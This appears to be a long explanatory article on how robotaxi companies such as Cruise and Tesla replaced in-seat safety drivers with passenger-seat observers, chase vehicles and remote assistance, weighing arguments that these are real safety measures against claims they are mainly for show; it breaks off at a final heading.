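# Chase Vehicles and Passenger-Seat Observers as Interim Substitutes for Safety Drivers

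## Where the human sits when the safety driver leaves the driver's seat

Companies developing robotaxis (taxis that a computer drives) usually begin on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who takes over the steering wheel and pedals when the automated system goes wrong. Their goal is a car with nobody aboard except the customers. Several companies have added an intermediate stage in which the employee leaves the driver's seat but stays close, either in the front passenger seat or in a second car that follows the robotaxi. Cruise (which General Motors owned), Tesla, and the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai all went through some version of this stage.

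A safety driver monitors the car and intervenes when necessary. Monitoring requires a view of the road and some training in the software's common mistakes. The driver's seat has all the controls needed to intervene, so someone sitting there can brake lightly or hard, steer round a cyclist, accelerate out of a junction, or drive the car home after a fault. An employee who moves to another seat can still do much of the monitoring but can no longer intervene in most of these ways.

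Companies accept that loss for two reasons. The obvious one is wages, since a robotaxi with a paid employee at the wheel saves nothing on labour and also carries expensive sensors. The other is that an empty driver's seat helps prove the software can drive the car. In the BBC's *CES 2020*, an account of a ride through Las Vegas with no one at the wheel, the reporter contrasted the trip with an earlier one on which a human's fingers had hovered just off the steering wheel. A bystander to that earlier ride could not have told how much of the good driving was due to the software. Mathews (2024), in *GM’s Cruise has removed humans from the driver’s seat*, described true driverless testing as an important step towards Cruise resuming a paid service.

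### Four places for the human

The front passenger seat is the closest substitute for the driver's seat. A passenger-seat observer is a company employee who sits there and can usually stop the car but not drive it. Tesla calls this person a safety monitor, and Chinese operators use safety supervisor or safety operator. The observer sees the road through the same windscreen as a driver would, but the mirrors are angled for the driver's seat. The observer's stop control is a button or switch that makes the automated car brake or pull over. When Cruise tried this arrangement in San Francisco in December 2020, the observer could stop the car in an emergency but had no standard driver controls, according to Automotive Fleet's *Cruise Tests Fully Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (2020). Gastelu (2020), in *GM’s autonomous Cruise cars now testing without drivers in San Francisco*, described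 a "kill switch". Neither report explains what the car did after someone pressed it.

Beijing's permit scheme added a further stage, in which the human sits in the back seat. From there, the attendant sees the road between the headrests and through the side windows but cannot reach the dashboard, so any stop control has to be a separate button or a handheld device. Fan (2022), in *Beijing grants autonomous driving permits to robotaxis*, reported that a supervisor would sit in the back to ensure safety but did not mention any controls.

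A chase vehicle, also called a follow car or trailing car, is a staffed car that stays with the robotaxi for the whole trip. Its crew can see the back of the robotaxi and the traffic on either side, but the robotaxi hides much of what is directly ahead of it. The crew cannot control the robotaxi unless the company has fitted a radio link that lets them stop it.

Someone in a remote operations centre sees what the car's cameras transmit, with a slight delay. They can advise the automated system through a screen or, in some set-ups, drive the car over the data link with a steering wheel and pedals. A company can use several of these positions at once, so a car with an empty cabin may still have a chase vehicle behind it and a person at a remote screen.

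### Who used which arrangement, and when

The Russian internet company Yandex put safety engineers in the passenger seat before Cruise did. It opened a ride service with this arrangement in the town of Innopolis in late August 2018, extended it to Moscow's Skolkovo district that October, and counted more than 1,750 rides within a few months. Automotive News Europe confirmed the seating and reported that the passengers were ordinary taxi customers who rode free. In January 2019, Yandex gave rides on public streets in Las Vegas with a safety engineer in the front passenger seat as the only employee in the car. If Yandex's account of Las Vegas is accurate, Automotive Fleet was wrong to call Cruise's 2020 test the first American deployment without a driver behind the wheel.

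Cruise's later steps come from Crowe's *Watch Cruise co-founder hail first driverless robotaxi in SF* (2021), and Tesla's come from Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Tesla's starting month in the table is inferred from Bloomberg Government's January 2026 report that the service had begun seven months earlier.

| Operator and place | Where the employee sat | Date | Source |
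|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Innopolis and Skolkovo | Passenger seat | From August 2018 | Yandex |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Front passenger seat | From December 2020 | Gastelu |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Nobody in the car (first trip) | November 2021 | Crowe |
| Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing | Front passenger seat | From April 2022 | Fan |
| Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing | Back seat | From November 2022 | Fan |
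| Cruise, Houston | Front passenger seat | October 2024 | Mathews |
| Tesla, Austin | Front passenger seat | From June 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Tesla, Austin | No monitor in the car (first customer rides) | January 2026 | Bloomberg Government |

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from the engineering standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, and companies adopt its standards voluntarily.

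In remote driving, a person who is not in the driver's seat does some or all of the driving in real time, which can include braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. Journalists often call this person a teleoperator, but SAE International's standard avoids the word because people use it inconsistently. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the automated system information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle, and the system still does the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops short of unexpected roadworks and a remote assistant draws it a new path round them. In another, a car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

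Remote assistance cannot replace a safety driver. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same distinction in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He said that calls for assistance affect how well the service runs, while the car remains fully responsible for driving safely. He saw one danger, that a car might not call for help when it should because its software does not detect a problem.

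SAE International and BSI have defined "remote" differently. Under SAE International's definition, a remote driver may be miles away, within sight of the car, or inside it, as long as he or she cannot reach the wheel and pedals. Someone in a chase vehicle who could steer or brake the robotaxi by radio would count. The March 2022 version of BSI's definition of assistance, since replaced, used "remote" only for people beyond the line of sight, so it would have excluded advice from the same chase vehicle. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* covers only tests that an in-vehicle fallback test driver oversees, and excludes remote driving and remote fallback testing. It was published in December 2020, the month in which Cruise's observers took their seats in San Francisco.

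### Level 4, fallback and minimal risk condition

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to what the human and the automated system each do. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 only within set conditions, such as certain streets, hours and weather.

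Levels 3 and 4 differ in who responds when the automated driving system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was built for. This response is called fallback. At Level 3, the system alerts a person who is ready to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes the wheel. At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In SAE's example, a Level 4 car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks, and summons help. The new September 2026 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) briefly describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving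 not needed to mitigate risk", though SAE cautions that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

Under the 2021 text, a car that stops in the middle of a traffic lane can satisfy the minimal risk condition, because the condition varies with the failure and the circumstances and includes a stop within the current path of travel. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that this reading makes Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, then a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it, so every such system is Level 4 and Level 3 ceases to exist.

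The Center's remedy was to split the term. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best the system can achieve given its own faults. The expected minimal risk condition is the best a fault-free system could achieve given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a car hits a deer, loses critical sensors, and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. It may only be able to stop in the lane, but the shoulder was available and the wheels still worked, so the system has failed to reach the expected condition, which was a stop on the shoulder. If the driveshaft had broken in heavy traffic instead, no system could have reached the shoulder, and a stop in the lane would meet both standards.

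A stop button that halts the car in a live lane ends the trip, but by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's test, it has not brought the car to safety if the car could have reached the kerb. An observer without a steering wheel cannot move the car there, so somebody has to climb into the driver's seat or drive the car remotely, or the system has to recover.

### What the observer is for

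The employee in the passenger seat is there to supervise the car and has a control for responding to a failure. This role looks redundant if a Level 4 system is its own fallback. SAE International states that a person inside a Level 4 car is a passenger, who has no role in operating it and need not supervise it or respond to a failure.

A manufacturer assigns a car's automation level according to what it intends the finished feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A prototype intended to be Level 4 is classed as Level 4 even while a test driver watches it and intervenes, and under the SAE standard it should not be reclassified as Level 2 for that reason. A Level 4 car can therefore have an observer without contradiction, but an outsider cannot tell from the label whether the car already performs as intended without that person.

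Built-in fallback also covers less than it seems to, because it starts only when the automated system detects a failure or detects that the car has left its set conditions. If the car misjudges the speed of an oncoming lorry while every sensor works, no fallback starts. This is a more urgent form of Koopman's undetected confusion, and it is the best reason for keeping a person watching the road.

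The fallback manoeuvre can itself cause harm. Mathews recounts the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's cars being taken off American streets. Another vehicle hit a woman, then a Cruise robotaxi ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. An observer might have felt the impact and pressed the stop control, but this would have helped only if the control stopped the car immediately. SAE International describes emergency levers for passengers in cars without driver controls, and says the system may respond by either stopping in its path or moving to the shoulder. A lever that sent the car to the shoulder would have triggered the same manoeuvre that dragged her.

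One of the standard's examples makes the observer's status even harder to determine. A person in the back seat holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go if a dog runs into the way. SAE International counts that person as a remote driver using a Level 2 feature, because the person is completing the job of watching the road. An observer with a stop button on a city street does something very similar. The difference is whether the design relies on somebody watching, which the company knows better than anyone outside it.

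One view is that a passenger-seat observer or a chase vehicle is a real safety measure, because it keeps a trained person close enough to limit the damage while the company learns whether its system can drive alone. The other is that the arrangement mainly lets a company call its cars driverless, while the person nearby can do too little to make up for the missing driver. The two views differ on whether a person with a stop control can act in time to prevent a crash, what the crew of a chase vehicle can do in an emergency, what the crash record shows, the arrangement's legal status, and how this interim stage ends.

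## The case that these arrangements are real safety measures

Cruise, Tesla and the officials who run Beijing's permit scheme all describe removing the safety driver as a gradual process, in which the employee first leaves the driver's seat and later leaves the car. Their reasons, scattered across blog posts, press interviews and earnings calls, form one argument. A system that its makers judge ready may still fail in ways that no test has shown. If a company removed all its staff at once, nobody would be on hand to help the public when those failures happened. An observer who can stop the car limits the harm and can tell the engineers what happened. A car that nobody can casually take over also gives a more accurate test of the software than one whose driver corrects it early.

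### Failures that testing has not found

Cruise had tested its cars over more than two million miles in San Francisco before it emptied the driver's seat, according to its chief executive at the time (Ammann, 2020, *Cruise To Be 1st To Send Self-Driving Cars Onto San Francisco Streets*). Even that much testing can leave many rare failures undiscovered. Suppose the city contains a hundred different situations that the software mishandles, such as a fallen power line or an odd layout of roadworks, and a car meets each one on average once in two million miles. If they occur at random, each has about a 37% chance (1/e) of never appearing during the tests. The company would have missed about 37 of the hundred, and a car would meet one of those 37 roughly once every 54,000 miles. The number of situations and their frequency are invented, but they show how regular surprises can follow a long and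 successful test programme.

Beijing's officials had a shorter record to rely on in April 2022, when they let Baidu and Pony.ai remove the operator from the driver's seat in 14 robotaxis. *Beijing further tests driverless ride-hailing services, allowing removal of safety operator* (2022), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites officials as saying that road tests in the city had passed 80,000 kilometres in six months without a safety accident, and that this laid a solid foundation for the next step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because cars that averaged one accident every 27,000 kilometres would still have about a 5% chance of driving 80,000 without one. Until then, passenger trips in Beijing had also had an operator in the driver's seat, ready to take over, who may have contributed to the clean record.

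These limits are a reason to start with a small fleet. The Verge Today (2020) put Cruise's fleet at 200 electric Chevrolet Bolts. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would run into one of the hypothetical undiscovered traps about every three days. Five cars would run into one about every three and a half months. The risk per mile is the same, but with five cars the engineers would have months to find the cause of one failure before the next.

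Most operators have reasoned roughly this way. Mathews (2025), in *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*, described the usual limits on a new service: a boundary the cars may not cross, a ban on highways, service only for family and friends, or an employee in the passenger seat or back seat. Baidu's first riders in Beijing could hail a car only between 10:00 and 16:00. On this view, the observer is one of several precautions, and the company removes each one as its confidence grows.

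### Why the employee leaves the driver's seat

A small fleet on quiet streets would work just as well with a safety driver, who can do more in an emergency than any observer. Supporters therefore need a reason to remove the safety driver before the company is ready to run the car with no one inside. Ammann's reason was that "safely removing the driver is the true benchmark of a self-driving car."

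The benchmark matters because safety drivers interfere with what they are there to measure. When a car hesitates halfway through a left turn, a careful driver takes the wheel. The engineers then know that the driver was worried, but not whether the car would have completed the turn. They can replay the moment in a simulator, but they have to guess how the other drivers would have reacted. An observer with only a stop control has good reason to save it for serious trouble and let the car finish an awkward manoeuvre alone, because pressing it may leave the car standing in traffic.

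With nobody in the driver's seat to take the wheel, the system also has to carry out its own fallback, and remote staff have to handle real calls. In Tesla's cars without monitors, according to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, the software reportedly ignores a passenger who tugs at the steering wheel, so nobody inside can quietly help it steer.

A company could get much of this by telling its safety drivers to intervene only when a crash was near. That would be safer than using an observer if the drivers obeyed, but a person with a foot over the brake who expects to be blamed for any collision will probably not wait. The argument that removing the safety driver gives a truer test is therefore good only for a system whose drivers already intervene very rarely. If a car still needs frequent correction, engineers can already learn what to fix from the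 safety drivers' interventions.

### Cruise in San Francisco, December 2020

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise had been allowed to test with safety drivers since 2015 and received a permit to test without them in October 2020. The new permit covered five cars on specified streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour, day or night. SFBay (2020), quoting the department, reported that the cars would not test in heavy fog or heavy rain.

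In October a Cruise spokesperson could not tell The Verge whether an employee would stay in the passenger seat or whether chase vehicles would follow the cars. In a post that month, Ammann invited San Franciscans to wave at passing Cruise cars and added that there might not be anyone inside.

The first trip, which Cruise announced on 9 December, had an employee in the passenger seat. Axios' *Cruise unleashes driverless test cars in San Francisco* (2020) described the company's video of a night drive through a residential neighbourhood where the only other cars were parked. A Cruise spokesperson told Axios that the employee could stop the car with a "kill switch" but could not drive it. TechYes (2020) reported that all Cruise's vehicles had an emergency switch in the centre channel near the gear shift, which may have been the same control. AARP's *GM to Put Driverless Taxis on the Streets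 of San Francisco* reported that staff also monitored the cars remotely, but it did not explain what they could do if a car went wrong.

Cruise planned to proceed from there in small steps. It expected its own employees to be the only riders at first. The company told Fox News that it would later move the monitor to the rear seat, as Gastelu reported. Ammann told Axios that the cars would begin in a few neighbourhoods and then expand to new areas and times of day until they ran everywhere, around the clock.

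Cruise also had reason to be cautious because it needed the public's trust. Ray Wert, a company spokesman, called the work "a trust race as much as it is a technology race", and AARP noted that residents often worried more about pedestrians and cyclists than about the people in the cars. An early injury would have made people less willing to accept tests on their streets, so it was in the company's own interest for the observer to work.

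The stop control suited the first trip well. On a dark residential street with no moving traffic, a car that stops in its lane is unlikely to be hit from behind, and the observer has less to watch. Both advantages shrink as the cars move to busier streets and hours. For the observer to protect the public throughout the expansion, the control has to work in much harder conditions than those in the video.

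Cruise later returned to using passenger-seat observers. The California DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect in 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). A year later, when Cruise resumed testing without safety drivers in Houston, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the employees in the passenger seats "maintain controls to stop the vehicle at any time." Cruise had already run cars with nobody aboard, so its decision to put the observer back is some evidence that its managers found the person useful, though a company trying to win back regulators and the public would have wanted a visible precaution anyway.

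### Tesla in Austin, June 2025

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the most quoted statement of the supporters' case before the service had carried any customers. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that public rides would tentatively start on 22 June, but that the date might move because Tesla was "super paranoid about safety". Cheddar's *Musk says Tesla’s robotaxi service to ‘tentatively’ launch in Austin* reports that he had already told CNBC that Tesla would at first monitor the taxis remotely and keep them to certain parts of the city.

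Tesla did not change its launch date. Condon (2025) reported in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* that the company began with 10 or 12 cars, remote monitoring and "a person in the passenger seat in case of trouble." According to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, the invitations went largely to Tesla's prominent online supporters, and the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, with limits in bad weather. TechSpot reported that the cars avoided highways and complex intersections.

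Angry Bear's *The robotaxis that aren’t* (2025) quotes a column reporting that Tesla had promised a launch with no one in the vehicle, was not ready for it, and put employees aboard instead. The column adds that every robocar company had used an employee on board for testing, including tests with passengers, and that most did so for many years. Supporters can fairly say that Tesla behaved as a cautious company should, because it did not run empty cars when it found that it was not ready to.

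*U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes two videos from the first day of Tesla's service, which ran with monitors in the cars. In one, by the Tesla investor Rob Maurer, the car hesitates at an intersection, enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and crosses a double yellow line to reach a left-turn lane while somebody honks. In the other, posted by Ed Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, a car brakes hard after passing parked police vehicles that were not in its immediate path. Niedermeyer wrote that it nearly stopped twice on public roads, which he called "downright unsafe." NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, contacted Tesla the next day.

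Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no collision and does not say what the monitors did, but a stop control would have been a poor remedy in either case. Pressing it in Maurer's car could have left the car stopped in the wrong lane, facing traffic, when the safest course was probably to let it keep moving and clear the lane. In Niedermeyer's video, the fault was unnecessary braking, which a person who could only make the car brake could not have corrected. A safety driver could have steered out of the first situation and accelerated out of the second.

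Observers are also said to report what happened, but outsiders learned of these faults from riders' phone videos. Anything the monitors reported went to Tesla, which had asked NHTSA before the launch to keep its answers about the robotaxi programme confidential, according to the trade outlet Electrek. Tesla's engineers may have learned a great deal from the monitors, but the public could not check how much they learned or what the company changed as a result.

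Musk continued to stress caution. In July 2025 he told investors Tesla did not "want to take any chances", but in the same answer he said the service area and the number of cars would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". Fortune (2025) found this combination hard to believe from a four-week-old service with about a dozen vehicles. When an analyst asked in October about removing the safety staff in Austin by the end of the year, Musk again said Tesla would be very cautious and paranoid about safety, according to Teslarati.

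Tesla's next steps fit the gradual argument better than the word "hyper-exponential" does. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported that in January 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company was starting with a few cars without monitors inside a larger fleet that still had them. Observers also saw a chase car behind the robotaxis. Joe Tegtmeyer, who filmed one of the rides, guessed that Tesla was using it "for validation", though BGR noted that nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. If he was right, the chase car also supports the gradual argument, because it kept trained people nearby after the last employee had left the cabin.

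Elluswamy has since offered the results as proof, saying in Longport's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, from July 2026, that the robotaxis have driven over 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities with an impeccable safety record. That is Tesla's own assessment, and the crash reports it must file with NHTSA are a better check. By the same arithmetic as in Beijing, even a perfect record over that distance could not rule out a rate of about one serious crash per 130,000 miles.

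### The observer's other duties

Observers have nothing urgent to do for most of a shift. They can help a robotaxi that has no driver in ways other than using the stop control, which press accounts of both launches focus on.

An observer can help get a stopped car moving again. Musk said before the Austin launch that a remote support team would help cars that got stuck, according to Mathews. The observer can call that team and explain what the cameras do not make clear, for example that a road worker is waving the car through, or get out and move a traffic cone. If nothing else works, Tesla's Model Y robotaxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, so an employee with the right training and authority could change seats and drive the car out of the way. This is much slower than a safety driver's response, but a car blocking a lane can often wait a minute.

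An observer can also help riders, who may leave a belt unfastened, fall ill, or open a door into a cycle lane. AARP reported that the rules California's regulators approved in November 2020 for paid rides required companies to plan how to minimise risk for all riders, including those with limited mobility or impaired vision. An observer can guide a blind passenger to the right door better than a voice from a loudspeaker can. This duty to riders mattered more in Austin, where the passengers were customers, than in Cruise's early tests, which carried only employees.

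Police officers and firefighters may gain the most from having somebody in the car. Operators such as Waymo and Zoox give emergency services guides dozens of pages long on handling their vehicles, and train local crews before a launch. About a month before Tesla's launch, Austin's fire and transportation departments told Mathews they had not received Tesla's guide. Andre Jordan, a division chief at the fire department, said the company had promised the guide and training. He also said it had made four changes to its launch plans that reassured him, but he would not say what they were. The city could not require any of this, because Texas law gave it no enforcement authority over the service.

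When a robotaxi has stopped on a fire hose, an observer in the car can tell firefighters what it will do, hold it still, and call the remote team, so they do not have to consult a manual. This is a real gain in safety for a company whose preparations with the emergency services are incomplete. It depends very little on fast reactions, and most of the objections to the stop control do not undermine it.

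### The step that depends on time

The rest of the supporters' case depends on the observer noticing a problem, deciding that it is a failure, and stopping the car before it hits anything. Supporters mostly assume that an observer without pedals can do this in time, but how long it takes should be measured. Much of their argument would hold even if observers proved too slow, but this part would not.

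A small fleet limits the number of crashes even if the observer reacts slowly. If Cruise had sent out all 200 of its cars with nobody aboard, cutting the number to five would have reduced expected crashes per day by 97.5%. To match that, observers in all 200 cars would have had to prevent 39 of every 40 crashes. The five-car limit therefore almost certainly prevented more injuries in San Francisco in the first months than the observers did.

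A supporter can reasonably reply that engineers need a certain number of miles to find the remaining failures, and that a smaller fleet only spreads those miles over a longer period. The precautions that matter are therefore the ones that reduce harm per mile, and only easy streets and the observer do that. As the company moves to harder streets, the observer is the only one of the two that remains.

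The value of the arrangement depends on the share of dangerous failures that the observer can stop in time. Some failures develop slowly enough for almost anyone to catch. A car creeping towards a flooded underpass or rolling up to a fire engine's hose gives several seconds' warning, and stopping is the right response. Others, such as a misjudged gap in front of an oncoming lorry, may be over before the observer is sure that anything is wrong, and stopping halfway across the junction could make the crash worse. Cruise and Tesla can reasonably describe the observer as a safety measure if most of the undiscovered failures are slow. If the failures that injure people are mostly sudden, the observer is useful for cones, riders and fire crews but does little to stop the crashes that companies employed safety drivers to prevent. A company could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often its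 observers pressed the control and how often its engineers, after replaying the event, concluded that the car would otherwise have hit something.

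## The case that they are mainly for show

Critics of these arrangements object that the company pays for a human and then puts that person where he or she can do less; they rarely object to having a human nearby. The Autopian's *Why Are Tesla Robotaxi Safety Drivers Sitting In The Wrong Seat?*, which appeared within a week of Tesla's Austin launch in June 2025, called Tesla's choice of seat "pure theater". It granted that there was "no shame" in using a safety driver, since nearly every large robotaxi company had started that way. Waymo planned to use safety drivers in New York even though it had run cars without them in other cities for years.

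Anyone with a stop control is an improvement over an empty car, which is the comparison supporters make. Critics instead compare the observer with a safety driver, who costs the company the same and can do more.

### The same wage for less control

An observer works the same shift in the same car as a safety driver would, so moving the employee to the passenger seat saves no wages. Every car the company adds still needs another employee.

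An employee moved to the passenger seat also loses most of the controls. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) argued that the move "actually reduces safety", because a supervisor at the wheel has more ways to correct an error than one with a kill switch. Brad Ideas' *Tesla Misses Robotaxi Launch Date, Goes With Safety Drivers*, a June 2025 column by Brad Templeton, who writes about automated vehicles for Forbes, noted that riders' videos showed on-screen buttons for "stop in lane" and for pulling over. Tesla's monitors also kept a finger on the button of the right-hand door handle, which Tesla had probably turned into a stop control. They could reach across to the wheel, but The Autopian saw no quick way for them to get to the pedals.

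Electrek's example came from a test ride by Ark Invest, an investment firm that holds and promotes Tesla shares. The car could not complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor had to get out in the road, walk to the driver's door and drive the rest of the trip by hand. Ark had edited its video, so viewers could not tell how long this took. The Autopian mentioned a report of a similar rescue in the service's first week. A safety driver could have finished the turn without getting out among moving cars. The two incidents show that changing seats, the observer's last resort, carries its own risk, but they do not show how often this happened.

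The Autopian also commented on the first-day video in which a Tesla strayed into an oncoming lane. The monitor let the car continue, perhaps because there was little traffic. Stopping there would probably have been worse.

### Nobody else needed the driver's seat

Templeton compared Tesla's monitor to a driving instructor, who also sits in the passenger seat and sometimes grabs the wheel. Because this works well enough for driving schools, he did not think Tesla's arrangement was more dangerous than having learners on the road. But the instructor sits there because the student needs the driver's seat, which software does not. Templeton found it "hard to come up with any reason other than just how it looks" for putting the monitor there. The arrangement let Tesla say truthfully that nobody was in the driver's seat.

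Templeton had the same doubt about earlier operators. He put "driverless" in quotation marks when he recalled Cruise's first such ride in San Francisco, which had an employee in the passenger seat. He defines a safety driver as any responsible person in the car who supervises the driving and can intervene, wherever that person sits. By that definition, Cruise still had a safety driver in December 2020, and so did Tesla in June 2025. He added that where the law requires a safety driver, some companies have moved that person to the passenger seat in the hope of seeming not to need one.

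Where the employee sits matters to him because a company still has far to go after moving the employee out of the driver's seat. He estimated that a service with safety drivers can run on software that needs help once a day, while a service without them needs software that can go more than 500,000 miles without help, roughly a human lifetime of driving. If a car covers 100 miles a day, the second kind of software has to be about 5,000 times as reliable. Software anywhere between those two levels could produce a smooth ride with an observer aboard, but on video the ride looks like evidence of the higher level.

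Tesla's practice in California supports the critics. According to Electrek, state rules kept Tesla from putting its employee in the passenger seat there, so its Bay Area service had an employee at the wheel. Electrek called the Austin service "virtually the same thing" with the employee on the other side. If so, the employee's position depended more on state rules than on what the software could do. Tesla could answer that it had prepared its small Austin service area more thoroughly, which would be a technical reason for the difference, but outsiders had no data to check this.

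The Autopian noted that people accept less safety in cars to get other things they want, such as ground clearance, which makes an off-road car handle worse. It argued that Tesla's only gain from the reduced safety was that its cars appeared more capable than they were.

Electrek's claim that there is "absolutely no reason" for the move other than optics is too strong, because it overlooks Cruise's reason, which is that the move is a truer test of the software. But that reason holds only for software that rarely needs help, and a company that needed someone to keep a finger on the stop button throughout every trip may not have had such software yet.

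Templeton also listed a strategy he called "Fake it 'till you make it", in which a company limits its service so severely that a serious crash is unlikely even though the software is not ready. Supporters count the small fleet among the precautions, but it could also be read as an example of this strategy. Before the Austin launch, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, noted that ten cars could run for a long time without a crash even if their technology were much worse than a human driver, because the United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles. If each car drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 365,000 miles a year. Even at ten times the average death rate, it would have about a 96% chance of getting through the year without a death. A small fleet does protect the public, but its clean record is weak evidence about the software, and the company can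 present that record as success.

### Tesla's announcement of 22 January 2026

Musk said repeatedly in 2025 that Tesla would offer unsupervised rides before the end of the year, according to Transport Topics (2026). In December he announced that the company was testing cars without occupants. On 22 January 2026, he posted on X that robotaxi trips had begun in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". He attached a rider's video, which Bloomberg Government traced to a former Tesla AI engineer. Gizmodo (2026) described it as filmed from the back seat of a car waiting at a red light, with nobody in the driver's seat. A forward-facing camera in the back seat would not show a vehicle following the car.

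SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* reported that Tesla's official account called the rides "full unsupervised". Ashok Elluswamy wrote more cautiously of "a few unsupervised vehicles" among cars that still carried monitors. Tesla said it would raise the proportion of unsupervised cars over time, according to CBT News, which also reported that its shares rose 4.2% that day. For a company worth over a trillion dollars, that is a gain of more than $40 billion. Shares in Uber and Lyft fell by more than 3% before recovering part of the loss.

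On the same day, Joe Tegtmeyer, the rider who made the guess about "validation", posted a video showing two robotaxis, each closely followed by a black Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi 'safety monitor'* concluded that the monitors had moved to the cars behind. It accepted that Musk's wording was technically true, since any monitor was in a different car, but called the implication of unsupervised driving "misleading at best". It also questioned why Tesla would need someone behind the robotaxi, ready to intervene, if the system were ready to run without a human. By Electrek's count, Waymo's cars had by then driven over 100 million miles without chase vehicles.

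The labour argument is even stronger against a chase vehicle than against a passenger-seat observer. The company runs two cars to earn one fare and pays at least one person to ride in the second. A reader commented under Electrek's article that one person in the following car would have to supervise both cars at once, and that the cars might make the same mistake at the same moment if they ran the same software. A cautious company would therefore want two people in the chase car, and Brad Ideas reported that witnesses had seen a crew of two in one in Austin in 2025. With two people behind every robotaxi, Tesla would use twice as much labour per ride as an ordinary taxi firm. Electrek called the method "not scalable" and "not cost-effective".

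Hurd (2026) wrote in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* that Musk had been "quite literal" and that few outlets had reported the spotters. InsideEVs did note a chase car in one rider's video but still called the launch a "huge milestone". Electrek saw the launch as a way to raise the share price and wrote that most of the day's rise came after Musk's post. The timing shows that the headline was valuable to Tesla, but not that Tesla used chase cars to get it. The cars would have undermined the headline for any investor who noticed them.

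### What outsiders knew about the following cars

Riders' videos showed Teslas following some of the robotaxis. Electrek inferred from the footage that the trailing cars "undoubtedly" had safety monitors inside, ready to intervene. Hurd's headline then stated this inference as fact, and the text credited Electrek. SlashGear was more careful, noting that neither Musk nor Tesla had explained the trailing cars' purpose and that the footage alone could not show whether the rides were supervised. Gizmodo asked Tesla whether the unsupervised rides involved a chase car and had received no answer when it published.

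Nobody outside the company has confirmed how many people sat in each following car, what training they had, or whether they had a radio control that could stop the robotaxi. Without one, a crew could have watched, recorded and helped after a crash, but could not have done a safety monitor's job. Electrek's claim that Tesla had only moved its monitors may therefore have been too generous to Tesla.

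Musk came closest to an explanation on Tesla's earnings call of 28 January. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), he said the first rides without a monitor were randomly selected paid rides and that "maybe as of maybe yesterday or so" there was no longer a chase car. He added that Tesla was being very cautious because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents. This implies that chase cars followed the robotaxis until about 27 January, five days after the announcement, but he did not say what they were for. His remark was also hedged, and he has an interest in how the service is seen. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, written some time later, still suggested that a monitor in a separate car might be following.

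If Musk's dates are right, the chase cars cannot have validated much during the public rides. Jalopnik reported that a crowdsourced tracker had counted at most eight unsupervised cars in Austin. Eight cars driving 100 miles a day for five days would cover 4,000 miles, less than 1% of the distance Templeton thought a car without a safety driver should be able to go. Tesla must have relied mainly on evidence from earlier tests or accepted the risk without much evidence.

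Unsupervised rides were also hard to find. According to Gizmodo, David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, began trying to get one after the announcement and had taken 54 robotaxi rides without success by the night of 28 January. If Tesla assigned unsupervised rides at random and they made up at least one in 18 rides, the chance of missing 54 times in a row would have been less than 5%. Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving preview rides to its most loyal online supporters, which would contradict Musk's account. Fortune (2026) could not establish how many unsupervised rides had taken place.

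### Whether "unsupervised" was accurate

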